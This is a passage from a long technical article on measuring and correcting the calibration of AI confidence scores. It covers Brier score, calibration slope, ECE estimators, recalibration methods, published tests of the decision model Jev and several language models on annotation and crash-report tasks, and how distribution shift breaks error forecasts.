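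Giving every decision a score of 0.894 would reduce both reliability and resolution to zero and leave a Brier score of 0.0948. The bank's original scores are miscalibrated but have a lower Brier score. Correcting them perfectly at each level would lower it by only 0.0011, to 0.0884.

Because the Brier score includes the uncertainty term, a low score isn't by itself evidence of calibration. A system that is right 99% of the time and gives every decision a confidence of 0.97 would have a Brier score of 0.0103, far below the bank's, but its forecast error rate would be 3%, three times the actual rate.

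### Slope, intercept and the four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians usually describe miscalibration with two numbers from a regression. They first convert each probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 into 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60. They then fit

log odds of being right = *a* + *b* × log odds of the score.

The coefficient *b* is the calibration slope, and calibrated scores have a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are not spread out enough. The bank's slope is about 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.71, so its scores are clearly too spread out.

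Analysts usually estimate the calibration intercept by fixing the slope at 1 and fitting *a* alone. The intercept then measures whether the scores are too high or too low overall, with a target of 0. The bank's intercept is about −0.14, so its scores are slightly too high. The ratio of observed to expected events gives much the same information and is easier to read. The bank found 106 errors where it expected 95, a ratio of 1.12.

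A model can do well on either the intercept or the slope and badly on the other. When Van Calster and his co-authors applied a model for ovarian cancer to 894 women with ovarian tumours, they found 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, but the slope was 0.93, so the spread of the predictions was about right and their level was too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that did badly on both when doctors in Innsbruck tested it on 4,888 patients. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high and too extreme.

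The same 2019 paper arranges calibration in four levels:

- Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the overall frequency.
- Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
- Moderate calibration requires the predictions to match the frequencies at every level of predicted risk.
- Strong calibration requires them to match for every possible combination of the inputs.

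*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level of calibration implies the ones before it. The reverse isn't true. For example, a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 don't guarantee that the curve in a reliability diagram stays close to the diagonal.

The definition of calibration given earlier for AI decisions is moderate calibration. Van Calster and his colleagues call strong calibration utopian. Nobody can check it with a finite set of labels, because most combinations of inputs never occur twice.

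### Why a measured ECE can mislead

The value of ECE depends on the bins. With a separate bin for each score, the bank's ECE is 0.031. If 0.90 and 0.70 share a bin, overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and ECE falls to 0.019. With one bin for all scores, it is 0.011. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, so a vendor's ECE figure is incomplete without the bins used to compute it.

Using many narrow bins causes the opposite problem. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 20 decisions with a score of 0.70. Fourteen of them should be right, but chance will often make it 12 or 16, and the average gap between the score and the fraction correct is about 0.08. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated system with the bank's mix of scores would have an average ECE of about 0.011 on 1,000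 labels and about 0.035 on 100. The figure for 100 labels is higher than the ECE the bank measured for its miscalibrated system, so comparing ECE values from test sets of different sizes is unreliable.

Checking high scores takes the most labels, because errors at those scores are rare. Suppose the bank wants to know whether decisions scored 0.99 are wrong 1% of the time, as they should be, or 2%. In 100 labelled decisions, it would expect one error if the rate is 1% and two if it is 2%, but even at 2% there is a 13% chance of seeing none. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test, the bank needs about 1,000 labels at that score level alone.

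Some decision models also round their scores. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to extract facts from police reports of car crashes in Texas, such as whether a driver was using a phone. Jev's probabilities came in steps of 0.01, and none of its 2.4 million answers was zero. With rounded scores, one can compute ECE by grouping identical answers instead of using bins. But if fewer than 1% of reports mention some fact, a model whose lowest possible answer is 0.01 must overestimate how common it is. Rafe and Das prove that the calibration error is then at least 0.01 minus the true frequency.

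Finally, the usual ECE measures calibration only for the option the system chose. Suppose a model gives billing 0.70, cards 0.25 and loans 0.05, and billing is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero even if every misrouted message belonged in loans. This would matter if the bank automatically sent disputed messages to the second most likely department, or used the probabilities to plan each department's staffing.

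### Newer estimators, intervals and tests

There is a theoretical limit on how accurately anyone can measure calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of this limit for the average squared gap. If scores can take any value in some interval around *c*, then for every estimator and every sample size there are data on which the estimator's average error is at least, or arbitrarily close to, *c*(1 − *c*)/2.

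Suppose all scores lie very close to 0.5 and no two are the same. In one case, each decision has an even chance of being right, so the scores are calibrated. In another, decisions with certain scores are always right and the rest are always wrong, in a pattern too fine for any sample to reveal. The labels look alike in both cases, but the average squared gap between score and accuracy is 0 in the first and about 0.25 in the second. An estimate that can't tell the cases apart must therefore be off by about 0.125 in at least one of them.

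Real systems are unlikely to behave like the second world, and a mild smoothness assumption makes the problem manageable. Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, an estimator that doesn't use bins. It sorts the labelled cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next case's difference, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same score, so if scores in that region are 0.1 too high, both differences average −0.1. Their product averages 0.01, the squared gap, because the chance variation in the two outcomes is independent and cancels on average.

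On average, rankECE never exceeds the true value, and it falls short by at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *V* is the total amount the gap rises and falls across the range of scores. Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000 labels and no further assumptions, the estimate is guaranteed to fall within about 0.097 of its average with 95% probability, whereas the bank's squared calibration error is 0.0011. Typical errors should be much smaller than this worst case, but the method can't be relied on to detect small miscalibration in a small sample.

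V-ECE, the estimator that Berta, Braun and their colleagues propose, removes the upward bias by splitting the labels. It uses four fifths of them to learn where scores are too high and where they are too low, then measures the average gap in the learned direction on the remaining fifth. It repeats this until each fifth has been used for measurement. Where the learned direction is wrong, the contribution is negative on average, which lowers the estimate. For perfectly calibrated scores, the estimate is zero on average.

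A test of V-ECE used 176 yes/no classifiers and simulated outcomes, so the true calibration error was known. Most methods that learn and measure on the same labels overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. But on these test sets of roughly a thousand to ten thousand cases, plain ECE with 15 equally filled bins was about as accurate overall, despite being cruder in theory, and the difference was not statistically significant.

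For error forecasting, the direction of a calibration error estimate's bias matters more than the size of that bias. An operator who wants an upper limit on the forecast's error needs an estimate that tends to be too high, as ordinary ECE with many bins usually is. An estimate that tends to be too low is better for showing that a system is miscalibrated.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives an interval for the squared version of ECE. Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, which recalculates ECE on random resamples of the same data. Sun and colleagues find that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. They suggest that if their own interval reaches zero, a provider can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the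 test data. This argument is easiest to make with a small test set, because almost any model is then indistinguishable from a calibrated one.

The results of significance tests for calibration depend on sample size. Van Calster and colleagues warn that researchers take a non-significant result in a small sample as proof of good calibration, while in a very large sample a trivial gap becomes significant. They consider the best-known test, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, outdated. It compares observed and expected counts in groups of cases, but its result doesn't show the size or direction of any miscalibration.

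An operator who only wants to forecast the total number of errors can avoid most of these difficulties by using the signed gap. It is a simple average over the labelled decisions, so it needs no bins and has no upward bias. For the bank it is 0.011, and if errors are independent its 95% interval runs from about −0.008 to 0.030. The bank's forecasts could be anywhere from 8 errors per thousand decisions too high to 30 too low. This means 1,000 labels aren't enough to show that the scores are too high on average.

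Free software is available for most of these measures. In May 2026 the FDA, the American medical regulator, added a Python library called Calzone to its catalogue of tools for assessing medical devices. It calculates ECE, slope, intercept and several tests, with confidence intervals. According to the catalogue entry, the results can be misleading if the labels are wrong or if the test cases don't represent the people doctors will use the device on.

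### Repairing the scores

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores with a function fitted to labelled cases. Three methods are standard.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant *T* before softmax turns them into probabilities. The probabilities become less extreme if *T* is above 1 and more extreme if it is below 1. The fitted *T* gives the right answers in the labelled set the highest overall probability. The option with the highest raw score still gets the highest probability, so the decisions don't change.

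Platt scaling fits the regression from the previous section, with both *a* and *b* free, and uses the fitted probability as the new score. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It gives each score level its observed accuracy, except where a higher score goes with a lower accuracy. There it merges the levels involved and gives them their combined accuracy.

Applied to the bank's sample, as if every message had only two possible departments, the three methods give:

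| Original score | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.851 | 0.870 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.662 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| Errors per 1,000 | 106 | 125 | 106 | 106 |

Temperature scaling makes the forecast worse here. The best *T* is about 1.26, which pulls every score towards one half, including the scores of 0.70, which needed to go up. The forecast goes from 11 errors too few to 19 too many, and ECE rises slightly, from 0.031 to 0.033. Temperature scaling works well when a system is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident. Platt scaling has an intercept, which guarantees that the forecast number of errors matches the actual number on the labels used for fitting. Isotonic regression guarantees this too. It also reproduces the observed rate at each score level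 exactly here, but only because it was fitted to the same labels. A fair test of any of these methods needs labels that were not used for fitting.

Temperature scaling became popular through a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who found that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer image models were underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the same in three more recent models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while an older model had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. An operator therefore can't assume that a neural network's scores are too high,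 and lowering them all as a precaution may make the forecast worse.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of methods for correcting confidence scores. It covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, with tabular and image data but no language models. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score, because binned ECE favours stepped corrections and ignores any damage to the scores' ability to separate cases. Smooth corrections did better than stepped ones. The three best methods for yes/no tasks were Platt scaling and two close relatives of it. Isotonic regression did better when its steps were connected with sloping lines. On yes/no tasks with older kinds of classifier, no method reliably improved the scores, and several made them worse.

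Hekler and his co-authors, in contrast, found that a form of isotonic regression consistently beat temperature scaling on ImageNet. This may be partly because they judged the methods mainly by ECE. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, which has many more values to estimate than temperature scaling's single constant, so it benefits more from a large set of labels.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on the error rate. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and consider it defensible to estimate only the slope and intercept in small datasets. If the event is an error, the bank would need about 1,900 labels at its error rate of 10.6%, and a system with an error rate of 1% would need 20,000. Temperature and Platt scaling can work with fewer labels because they estimate only one or two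 numbers. But with 100 labels instead of 1,000, the interval for the bank's slope would be about three times as wide, from roughly 0.1 to 1.0.

Choosing which cases to label can reduce the amount of labeling needed. Rafe and Das deliberately included reports from the middle of the probability range, where Jev's answers were scarce, and then weighted the results to represent all reports. This produced 2,416 usable human judgments, but because their weights were unequal, they carried only as much information as about 1,265 equally weighted ones. Rafe and Das fitted each repair on half of the reports and tested it on the other half, keeping all judgments about a report in the same half. Platt scaling and isotonic regression each cut ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Separate Platt corrections for individual questions, fitted wherever a question had at least 20 positive labels, improved results on 10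 of 11 questions and made them slightly worse on the other, which asked about vehicle defects.

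## How well the scores of current AI systems predict their error rates

Published tests of confidence scores don't always give both the number of errors the scores implied and the number found, but the missing number can often be calculated from other figures. How closely the two numbers match depends partly on where the scores come from.

### Token probabilities, self-assessment and stated percentages

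Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in three ways. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no", they can read the probability it gave to the token, or fragment of text, "yes". Rafe and Das warn that this is the probability of the model choosing that word, which isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is yes. Developers can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is right, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

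Early results were mixed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models propose answers and then judge the probability that those answers were correct. Large models could predict whether they knew an answer, but according to Rafe and Das this ability got worse with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence percentages that models stated tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express confidence.

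Developers can also train for calibration directly. If a model earns a reward only for right answers, it earns the same reward whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead used a proper scoring rule to reward calibrated confidence. The Brier score shows why such a rule works. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The expected squared difference between *q* and the outcome is

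*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

A good training rule doesn't guarantee good scores, however. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a small open decision model whose training reward was 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to that choice. If training samples choices from the model's own probabilities, the average update moves each option's probability toward its true chance of being right, which is also the direction the Brier score would push it. But across 14 tasks, this training lowered the model's median ECE only from 0.144 to 0.128, and the scores remained nearly useless for ranking answers.

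### What TypeSafe AI has published about Jev

TypeSafe AI calls its training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". The company says on its website that training chatbots to match human preferences makes them overconfident, and promises that Jev returns "calibrated probabilities" that software can use to decide when to act alone. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives the example of a shop whose software uses Jev to judge whether a customer wants a refund and goes ahead if the confidence is above 85%. If the scores are calibrated, fewer than 15% of the decisions it acts on will be wrong.

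TypeSafe AI has published little that would let a customer check whether Jev's probabilities are calibrated. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, it has not released the reward, training data or architecture. Rafe and Das found no calibration measurements, and nothing in the documentation about how finely Jev rounds its probabilities. According to Islam, the company's launch post uses the predictions of large external models as reference probabilities. Agreement with those models would show that Jev is calibrated only if the models themselves are, and many large models are not.

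### Errors implied and errors found

Independent tests fill some of this gap. The following figures for Jev come from Islam (the first two rows), Ibrahim and Zaki (the third) and Rafe and Das (the fourth), or follow from numbers they report:

| Task | Decisions | Errors implied by the scores | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank messages | 1,232 | 147 | 253 |
| Choosing the result of a fair die roll | 400 | 68 | 324 |
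| Rating empathy in support conversations | 498 | about 32 | 313 |
| Yes/no questions about crash reports | per 1,000 | at least 21 | about 5 |

The scores implied far too few errors on the first three tasks and far too many on the last.

Islam is a data engineer at Verne, the firm that ran the bank test on 30 September 2026 and published it on its own blog. The messages came from Banking77, a public dataset of customers' messages sorted into 77 kinds of request.

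The ECE in this test was 0.086, the same as the gap between the mean score of 88.1% and the accuracy of 79.5%. Underconfidence in any score range would have made the gap smaller than the ECE, so Jev was overconfident or accurate in every range, apart from any underconfidence small enough (less than 0.001) to disappear in rounding. A forecast for any selection of score ranges would therefore have predicted too few errors or, at best, the right number.

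Jev was more overconfident at some scores than at others. It gave 41% of its answers a score of 1.0, which implies no errors, but about 13 of those roughly 505 answers were wrong. Answers with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. In 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct label a probability of exactly zero, and these messages account for about 30% of the errors.

With 50 labelled messages, temperature scaling reduced the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labelled messages reduced it only slightly further, to 0.058.

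The die test, which Islam cites from a GitHub post, is deliberately artificial. Jev chose 1 on all 400 trials, gave that answer a mean probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. Any other number would have been an equally good choice, so the only fault is the probability, which should have been about 17%.

### Jev and 19 language models on annotation tasks

Ibrahim and Zaki ran a much broader comparison, testing Jev and 19 language models on 7,977 texts from 18 public annotation tasks, with at most 500 texts per task. They used three of the tasks as a pilot, and the main results are medians over the other 15. The language models' scores are percentages they output as text.

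Ibrahim and Zaki had predicted that Jev would have a lower median ECE than every language model. Its median of 0.157 beat 16 of the 19, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075) did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did worst, at 0.333. The 2023 finding that language models overstate their confidence therefore still holds for many models, but some now state percentages that are better calibrated than the output of a model built for the purpose.

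Jev's figure of 0.157 uses its "confidence" field. A forecast of errors needs the probability of the chosen option instead, and the median figure for that probability is 0.168. On a typical task, the forecast could therefore be wrong by up to about 17 percentage points.

The gap between Jev and the best models is also uncertain. Over the 15 tasks, the 95% interval for the median is 0.108 to 0.233 for Jev and 0.046 to 0.137 for Opus 5. The language models' confidence scores were mostly a few round percentages, so their ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, Sonnet 5's ECE doubles to 0.156, slightly worse than Jev's, while Opus 5's is still better at 0.089. Chance also accounts for some of the measured ECE. A perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins would typically have an ECE of 0.04 or 0.05.

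The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Share of answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those answers | Opus 5's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of figurative language | 86% | 0.039 | 56% | 98% | 0.066 |
| Features of Indian English | 71% | 0.063 | 29% | 92% | 0.272 |
| Misinformation in headlines | 80% | 0.108 | 53% | 89% | 0.035 |
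| Power between Wikipedia editors | 61% | 0.233 | 40% | 64% | 0.046 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 57% | 0.302 | 64% | 61% | 0.073 |
| Empathy in support conversations | 37% | 0.538 | 78% | 38% | 0.514 |

On the median task, 81.5% of Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. If the scores were calibrated, at least 90% would be. Accuracy reached 90% on only three of the 14 tasks with any such answers, and was slightly below 90% on two more.

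Jev had the lowest ECE on Indian English of all 22 models in the main comparison, although Ibrahim and Zaki had expected its calibration there to be worse than usual because they thought its training data would contain little Indian English. The result is encouraging for Jev, but it also shows how hard it is to predict where a model's scores will fail.

### The empathy task

The worst failure was on a task of judging whether a reply in a peer-support conversation explores the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. There were 166 examples of each. Jev chose "not at all" for 422 of the 498 examples and was right on 185 of the 498, hardly better than guessing. Its accuracy was about the same at every level of confidence, so the scores did not indicate which answers were right.

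The scores also underestimated the total number of errors. With three options, the most probable one has a probability of at least one third, and accuracy stayed near 37%, so nearly all the gaps between score and accuracy must have the same sign. The ECE for the chosen option's probability, 0.565, is therefore close to the difference between the mean probability and the accuracy. This puts the mean probability at about 0.94, so an operator would have forecast about 32 errors, when there were actually 313.

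The language models were also poorly calibrated on this task. Each had an ECE of at least 0.48, including the three with the best medians. The labels aren't random, since an older classifier trained on labelled examples of the same task in a 2023 study reached an F1 score of 0.716, compared with 0.269 for Jev and 0.314 for the best language model. The annotators probably applied a narrower idea of "exploring" feelings than the prompt conveyed. If so, a model can apply a broader reading consistently, give high confidence scores, and be wrong by the labels nearly two thirds of the time. This mismatch would be the shared cause of error described earlier, affecting a whole task.

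AI systems aren't necessarily less confident when people disagree, either. Ibrahim and Zaki used a politeness task in which five people had rated each text, and compared the spread of those ratings with the confidence of six models, including Jev. The correlation was never above 0.14, and the only statistically significant correlations were positive, meaning the models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more.

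### Low accuracy with good calibration

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested eleven open decision systems. Three of them had median ECEs between 0.081 and 0.086 for the probability of the chosen option, about half of Jev's 0.178 on the same 14 tasks. But their median F1 scores were 12 to 24 points lower than Jev's. One of the three, Verdict, had an ECE of 0.086 on the Indian English examples, though it got only 1.9% of them right. It had to choose among 23 options and spread its probability widely, so the options it chose had low probabilities, roughly in line with its low accuracy.

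Another of the three, Von, reports a "confidence" equal to the gap between its two highest probabilities. This gap has a median ECE of 0.301. Von's probabilities are among the best calibrated of the decision models, but an operator who forecast errors from the gap instead would be using the worst-calibrated score of any of them.

Imperfect scores can still save money when they are used to choose which texts go to a larger model. Jev labelled the whole collection for $0.21, while the language models cost between $0.34 and $62.99. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, against 67.8% for Gemini alone, and the cost was 56% of Gemini's. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the combination was slightly more accurate than Haiku alone (63.9% against 62.2%) and cost 27% as much.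 For these savings, the scores must be lower for doubtful texts, but they don't have to predict the number of errors. It also helps that the two models make different mistakes.

### Crash reports and underconfidence

The crash reports are the only case in the earlier table where Jev's scores implied more errors than it made. Rafe and Das used Jev to answer 27 questions about each of 195,857 police reports from Texas, for about $30. Sixteen were yes/no questions, such as whether the report says that a driver fell asleep. Three people with graduate training in transport safety checked a selection of these answers in 400 reports, without seeing Jev's probabilities. They judged what each report said, not what had probably happened. Removing unclear and disputed cases left the 2,416 weighted judgments mentioned earlier.

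Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 4.8%, but "yes" was correct in only 2.7% of cases. Adding up the probabilities to estimate how often drivers fell asleep, skidded on water or hit an animal would have overestimated the total by about 80%.

These scores are probabilities of "yes", so they must be converted into a forecast of errors. Jev's precision was 90.2% and its recall 91.5%, so it answered "yes" in about 2.7% of cases. Even if each of those answers had a probability of 1, they would contribute only 2.7 points to the average score of 4.8%. The other 2.1 points or more come from "no" answers, where the probability of "yes" is the chance of being wrong. The scores therefore implied at least 21 errors per 1,000 answers, while the precision and recall imply that there were only about 5.

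The calibration slope was 1.63, which also means that the probabilities weren't extreme enough. The answer to most of these questions is obviously "no", because most reports don't mention a pregnant passenger or a burst tyre. Jev nearly always got these right but gave "yes" a probability of a few per cent when it should have been almost zero.

The pooled recalibration described earlier cut the ECE by a factor of 3.3 and brought the slope to 0.97. The results for single questions vary much more:

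| Does the report mention ... | Precision | Recall | ECE before | ECE after the question's own correction | Flagged reports that people must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an animal | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0% |
| alcohol | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 5% |
| a witness | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 19% |
| a vehicle defect | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0% |
| driving the wrong way | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 72% |
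| someone without a seat belt | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.027 | too few labels | 64% |

Recalibration improved the scores for wrong-way driving more than fourfold, but most of the reports Jev flagged as wrong-way driving were still false alarms. The labelled sample contained only five positive cases for seat belts, too few to fit a separate correction.

### Rare events and the smallest possible score

Part of the overestimate comes from the rounding described earlier, which kept Jev's probabilities for yes/no questions at 0.01 or above. (Jev can give an option in a multiple-choice question a probability of zero, as the bank test showed.)

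Pregnancy is the clearest example. In a random sample of 150,000 reports, Jev's probabilities added up to about 1,770 mentions of a pregnant person, but only about 170 reports had a probability above 0.5. The 140,000 reports with the lowest possible score, 0.01, added 1,400 mentions that probably don't exist, about 80% of the total.

For most questions, rounding accounts for the smaller part of the calibration error. Official crash records list phone use in about 0.43% of crashes, so a model that can't give a score below 0.01 must have a calibration error of at least 0.0057 against those records. Jev's actual error was 0.0203, so this limit accounts for just over a quarter of it. Recalibration can remove the limit by replacing 0.01 with a much smaller number.

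Rafe and Das recalibrated the probabilities, then added them up to estimate how many phone-use crashes are missing from the official records. The records contain 732 injury and fatal crashes a year in Texas attributed to phone use. For crashes not coded as phone use, the probabilities added up to another 1,334 a year, with a 95% interval of 1,091 to 1,522. People checked a sample of reports that Jev had flagged for phone use but that were not coded that way in the records, and they confirmed 90% of the flags.

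For missing seat belts, they confirmed only 15%, although the probabilities had added 1,049 crashes a year. Rafe and Das had to use the correction fitted to all questions together, but Jev's errors on seat belts were quite unlike its errors on other questions. The sum of the probabilities for a single question can be far off even if the sum over all questions is right.

### How many flagged reports people must read

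A safety office that wants to use these answers also needs to know how much checking they require. The overall error rate is a poor guide to this, because a system that always answers "no" about a rare event can meet a 5% error target while missing every case.

Rafe and Das therefore define a review budget over the reports that Jev flags. They sort the flagged reports by score and accept them from the highest score down for as long as the accepted group meets a target precision, such as 90%. The budget is the share of flagged reports left for people to read. They choose the score threshold on half of the labelled reports and measure the result on the other half, to avoid a threshold that suits only one sample by luck.

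The budget for all 16 yes/no questions together was 0.8%, but this figure is misleading for individual questions. In the table above, six questions needed no review, while wrong-way driving needed people to read 72% of the flagged reports. Jev can also miss many reports even when the budget is low. The budget for vehicle defects is zero because nearly all the flags are right, but Jev missed 46% of the reports that mention a defect, and people reading only flagged reports would not see those.

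The budget also depends heavily on the labels. Jev would flag about 20,000 reports a year for alcohol. About 5% of these, or roughly 1,000, need review when measured against the judgments of people who read the reports, but practically all of them do when measured against the official records. The records often omit things that the reports state, so many correct flags look like false alarms. The human labels also leave some doubt, since Rafe and Das excluded the cases that their readers found unclear or disagreed about. If Jev was wrong in all of those, the pooled budget rises from 0.8% to 6.9%.

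### What carries over to other tasks and models

A model's good calibration in one study is weak evidence about another task. Two language models appear in both large studies:

| Model | Median ECE on annotation tasks | ECE on crash reports | F1 on crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.003 | 0.885 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.023 | 0.908 |

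All the ECEs are lower on crash reports, where most answers are an easy "no", so they can only be compared within each column. Fable 5.1 was far better calibrated than Sol on the annotation tasks but far worse on the crash reports, even though it was more accurate there. This reversal may be partly due to differences in the prompts and reasoning settings. Ibrahim and Zaki added one line to an existing prompt and ran Sol with little reasoning, while Rafe and Das asked for a probability and put no limit on reasoning. An operator who changes the prompt may therefore need to recheck the calibration, even if the model and task stay the same.

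Corrections sometimes carry over between similar tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted one temperature per model on the three pilot tasks and applied it to the other 15. This lowered Jev's median ECE from 0.157 to 0.121, but the number of language models with a lower median ECE than Jev still rose from three to 15. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, had the best result, going from 0.312 to 0.060. But its temperature was 8.4, which turns a stated confidence of 95% into 59%. Most of its answers ended up with scores not far above one half. Such scores can forecast the total number of errors well, but they do little to distinguish one answer from another. The correction made calibration slightly worse for Opus 5, which was already well calibrated.

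A correction fitted on one task can make the forecast much worse on a dissimilar task. Jev's temperature on the annotation tasks was 2.66 because its scores there were too high, but its scores on the crash reports were too low. Applying the same temperature to the crash reports would reduce a confidence of 0.99 to 0.85. Hardly any of Jev's answers had a confidence above 0.99, so the forecast would rise to at least 150 errors per 1,000 answers, about 30 times the number that people found.

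## When the stream changes and the old calibration no longer holds

An operator who calibrates scores on last year's cases relies on this year's cases being similar. Researchers call any difference between the labelled past cases and the current stream a distribution shift. A shift can make an error forecast less accurate in several ways, and a correction that works for one kind of shift can make the forecast worse under another.

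### Three kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but each case has the same chance of each answer as before. Suppose half of the bank's past messages with a score of 0.90 were in English, and the model got 96% of them right. The other half were in Spanish, and it got 84% right. Overall, it got 90% right, so the scores were calibrated. The bank then opens branches in Spain, and Spanish messages become 80% of those with this score. Now only 86.4% of the decisions scored 0.90 are right, although no message has become harder. Messages with the same score can differ in difficulty, so the accuracy at that score depends on the mix.

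Under label shift, some correct answers become more or less common, but the cases that belong to each answer look the same as before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for lung X-rays during a pandemic. The virus causes the same kind of pneumonia as before, but many more patients have it, so the same X-ray is now more likely to come from an infected patient.

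Under concept shift, the relation between a case and its answer changes. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,000 messages dispute a payment, and the model sends them all to billing with a score of 0.90. The bank then makes the cards department responsible for disputes without updating the model's instructions. The 54 decisions that would have been right are now wrong. If the other six are still wrong, the expected number of errors rises from 95 to 149. The messages and scores are the same, so the forecast is still 95. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the inputs also stay the same, but random errors in the labels lower accuracy by the same amount for every kind of case.

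### How a new frequency changes the meaning of a score

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of label shift. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1:

new odds for the case = old odds for the case × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

Suppose a spam filter's scores are calibrated where half of all email is spam, so the overall odds of spam are 1. An email with a spam probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. If the share of spam falls to a fifth, the overall odds become 1/4 and the odds for this email become 4 × 1/4 = 1, so its spam probability should be 0.5.

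The same result comes from counting. Suppose the filter gives 80% of spam a probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and does the reverse for legitimate email. Two companies each receive 1,000 emails:

| | Half of the email is spam | A fifth of the email is spam |
|---|---|---|
| Emails scored 0.8 | 500, of which 400 are spam | 320, of which 160 are spam |
| Emails scored 0.2 | 500, of which 100 are spam | 680, of which 40 are spam |

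If both companies block everything scored 0.8, the scores predict 64 wrongly blocked emails at the second company, but there are 160. They also predict 136 missed spam emails, but there are 40. The predicted and actual totals are both 200 because this filter is equally accurate on spam and on legitimate email. For most filters, the predicted total would also be wrong.

### Can one model be calibrated for everyone?

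Molas argues that Jev's probabilities can't be calibrated for all its users, because Jev gives the two companies the same probability for the same email even though their mail differs.

A spam filter's scores can be calibrated at two companies that receive different mail, provided each email has the same chance of being spam at both and the model returns exactly that chance. Then 70% of the emails it scores 0.7 are spam, whatever the mix of mail. But if the same email has different chances of being spam at the two companies, as surely happens, no single score can be right for both. An unexpected invoice, for example, may well be genuine at an accounting firm but is probably spam at a primary school.

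One reply is that a developer can tell Jev more than what the email says, for example that the recipient is a primary school or that a fifth of its mail is spam. The two companies would then send different inputs, and a good enough model could give each of them calibrated scores. The evidence that Jev can do this is poor. Molas cites a test in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, the same kind of failure as in the die test described earlier. Molas also cites an experiment in which Jev's scores on multiple-choice questions were much worse calibrated than its scores on another question type for the same problem.

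Each user can also recalibrate the scores. Molas recommends this and suggests that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to fit Platt scaling. One set of scores still can't suit everyone if the model sees only the email, and in practice the same is probably true of Jev. But a company can get calibrated scores from Jev by recalibrating, and they will stay calibrated until the company's own mail changes.

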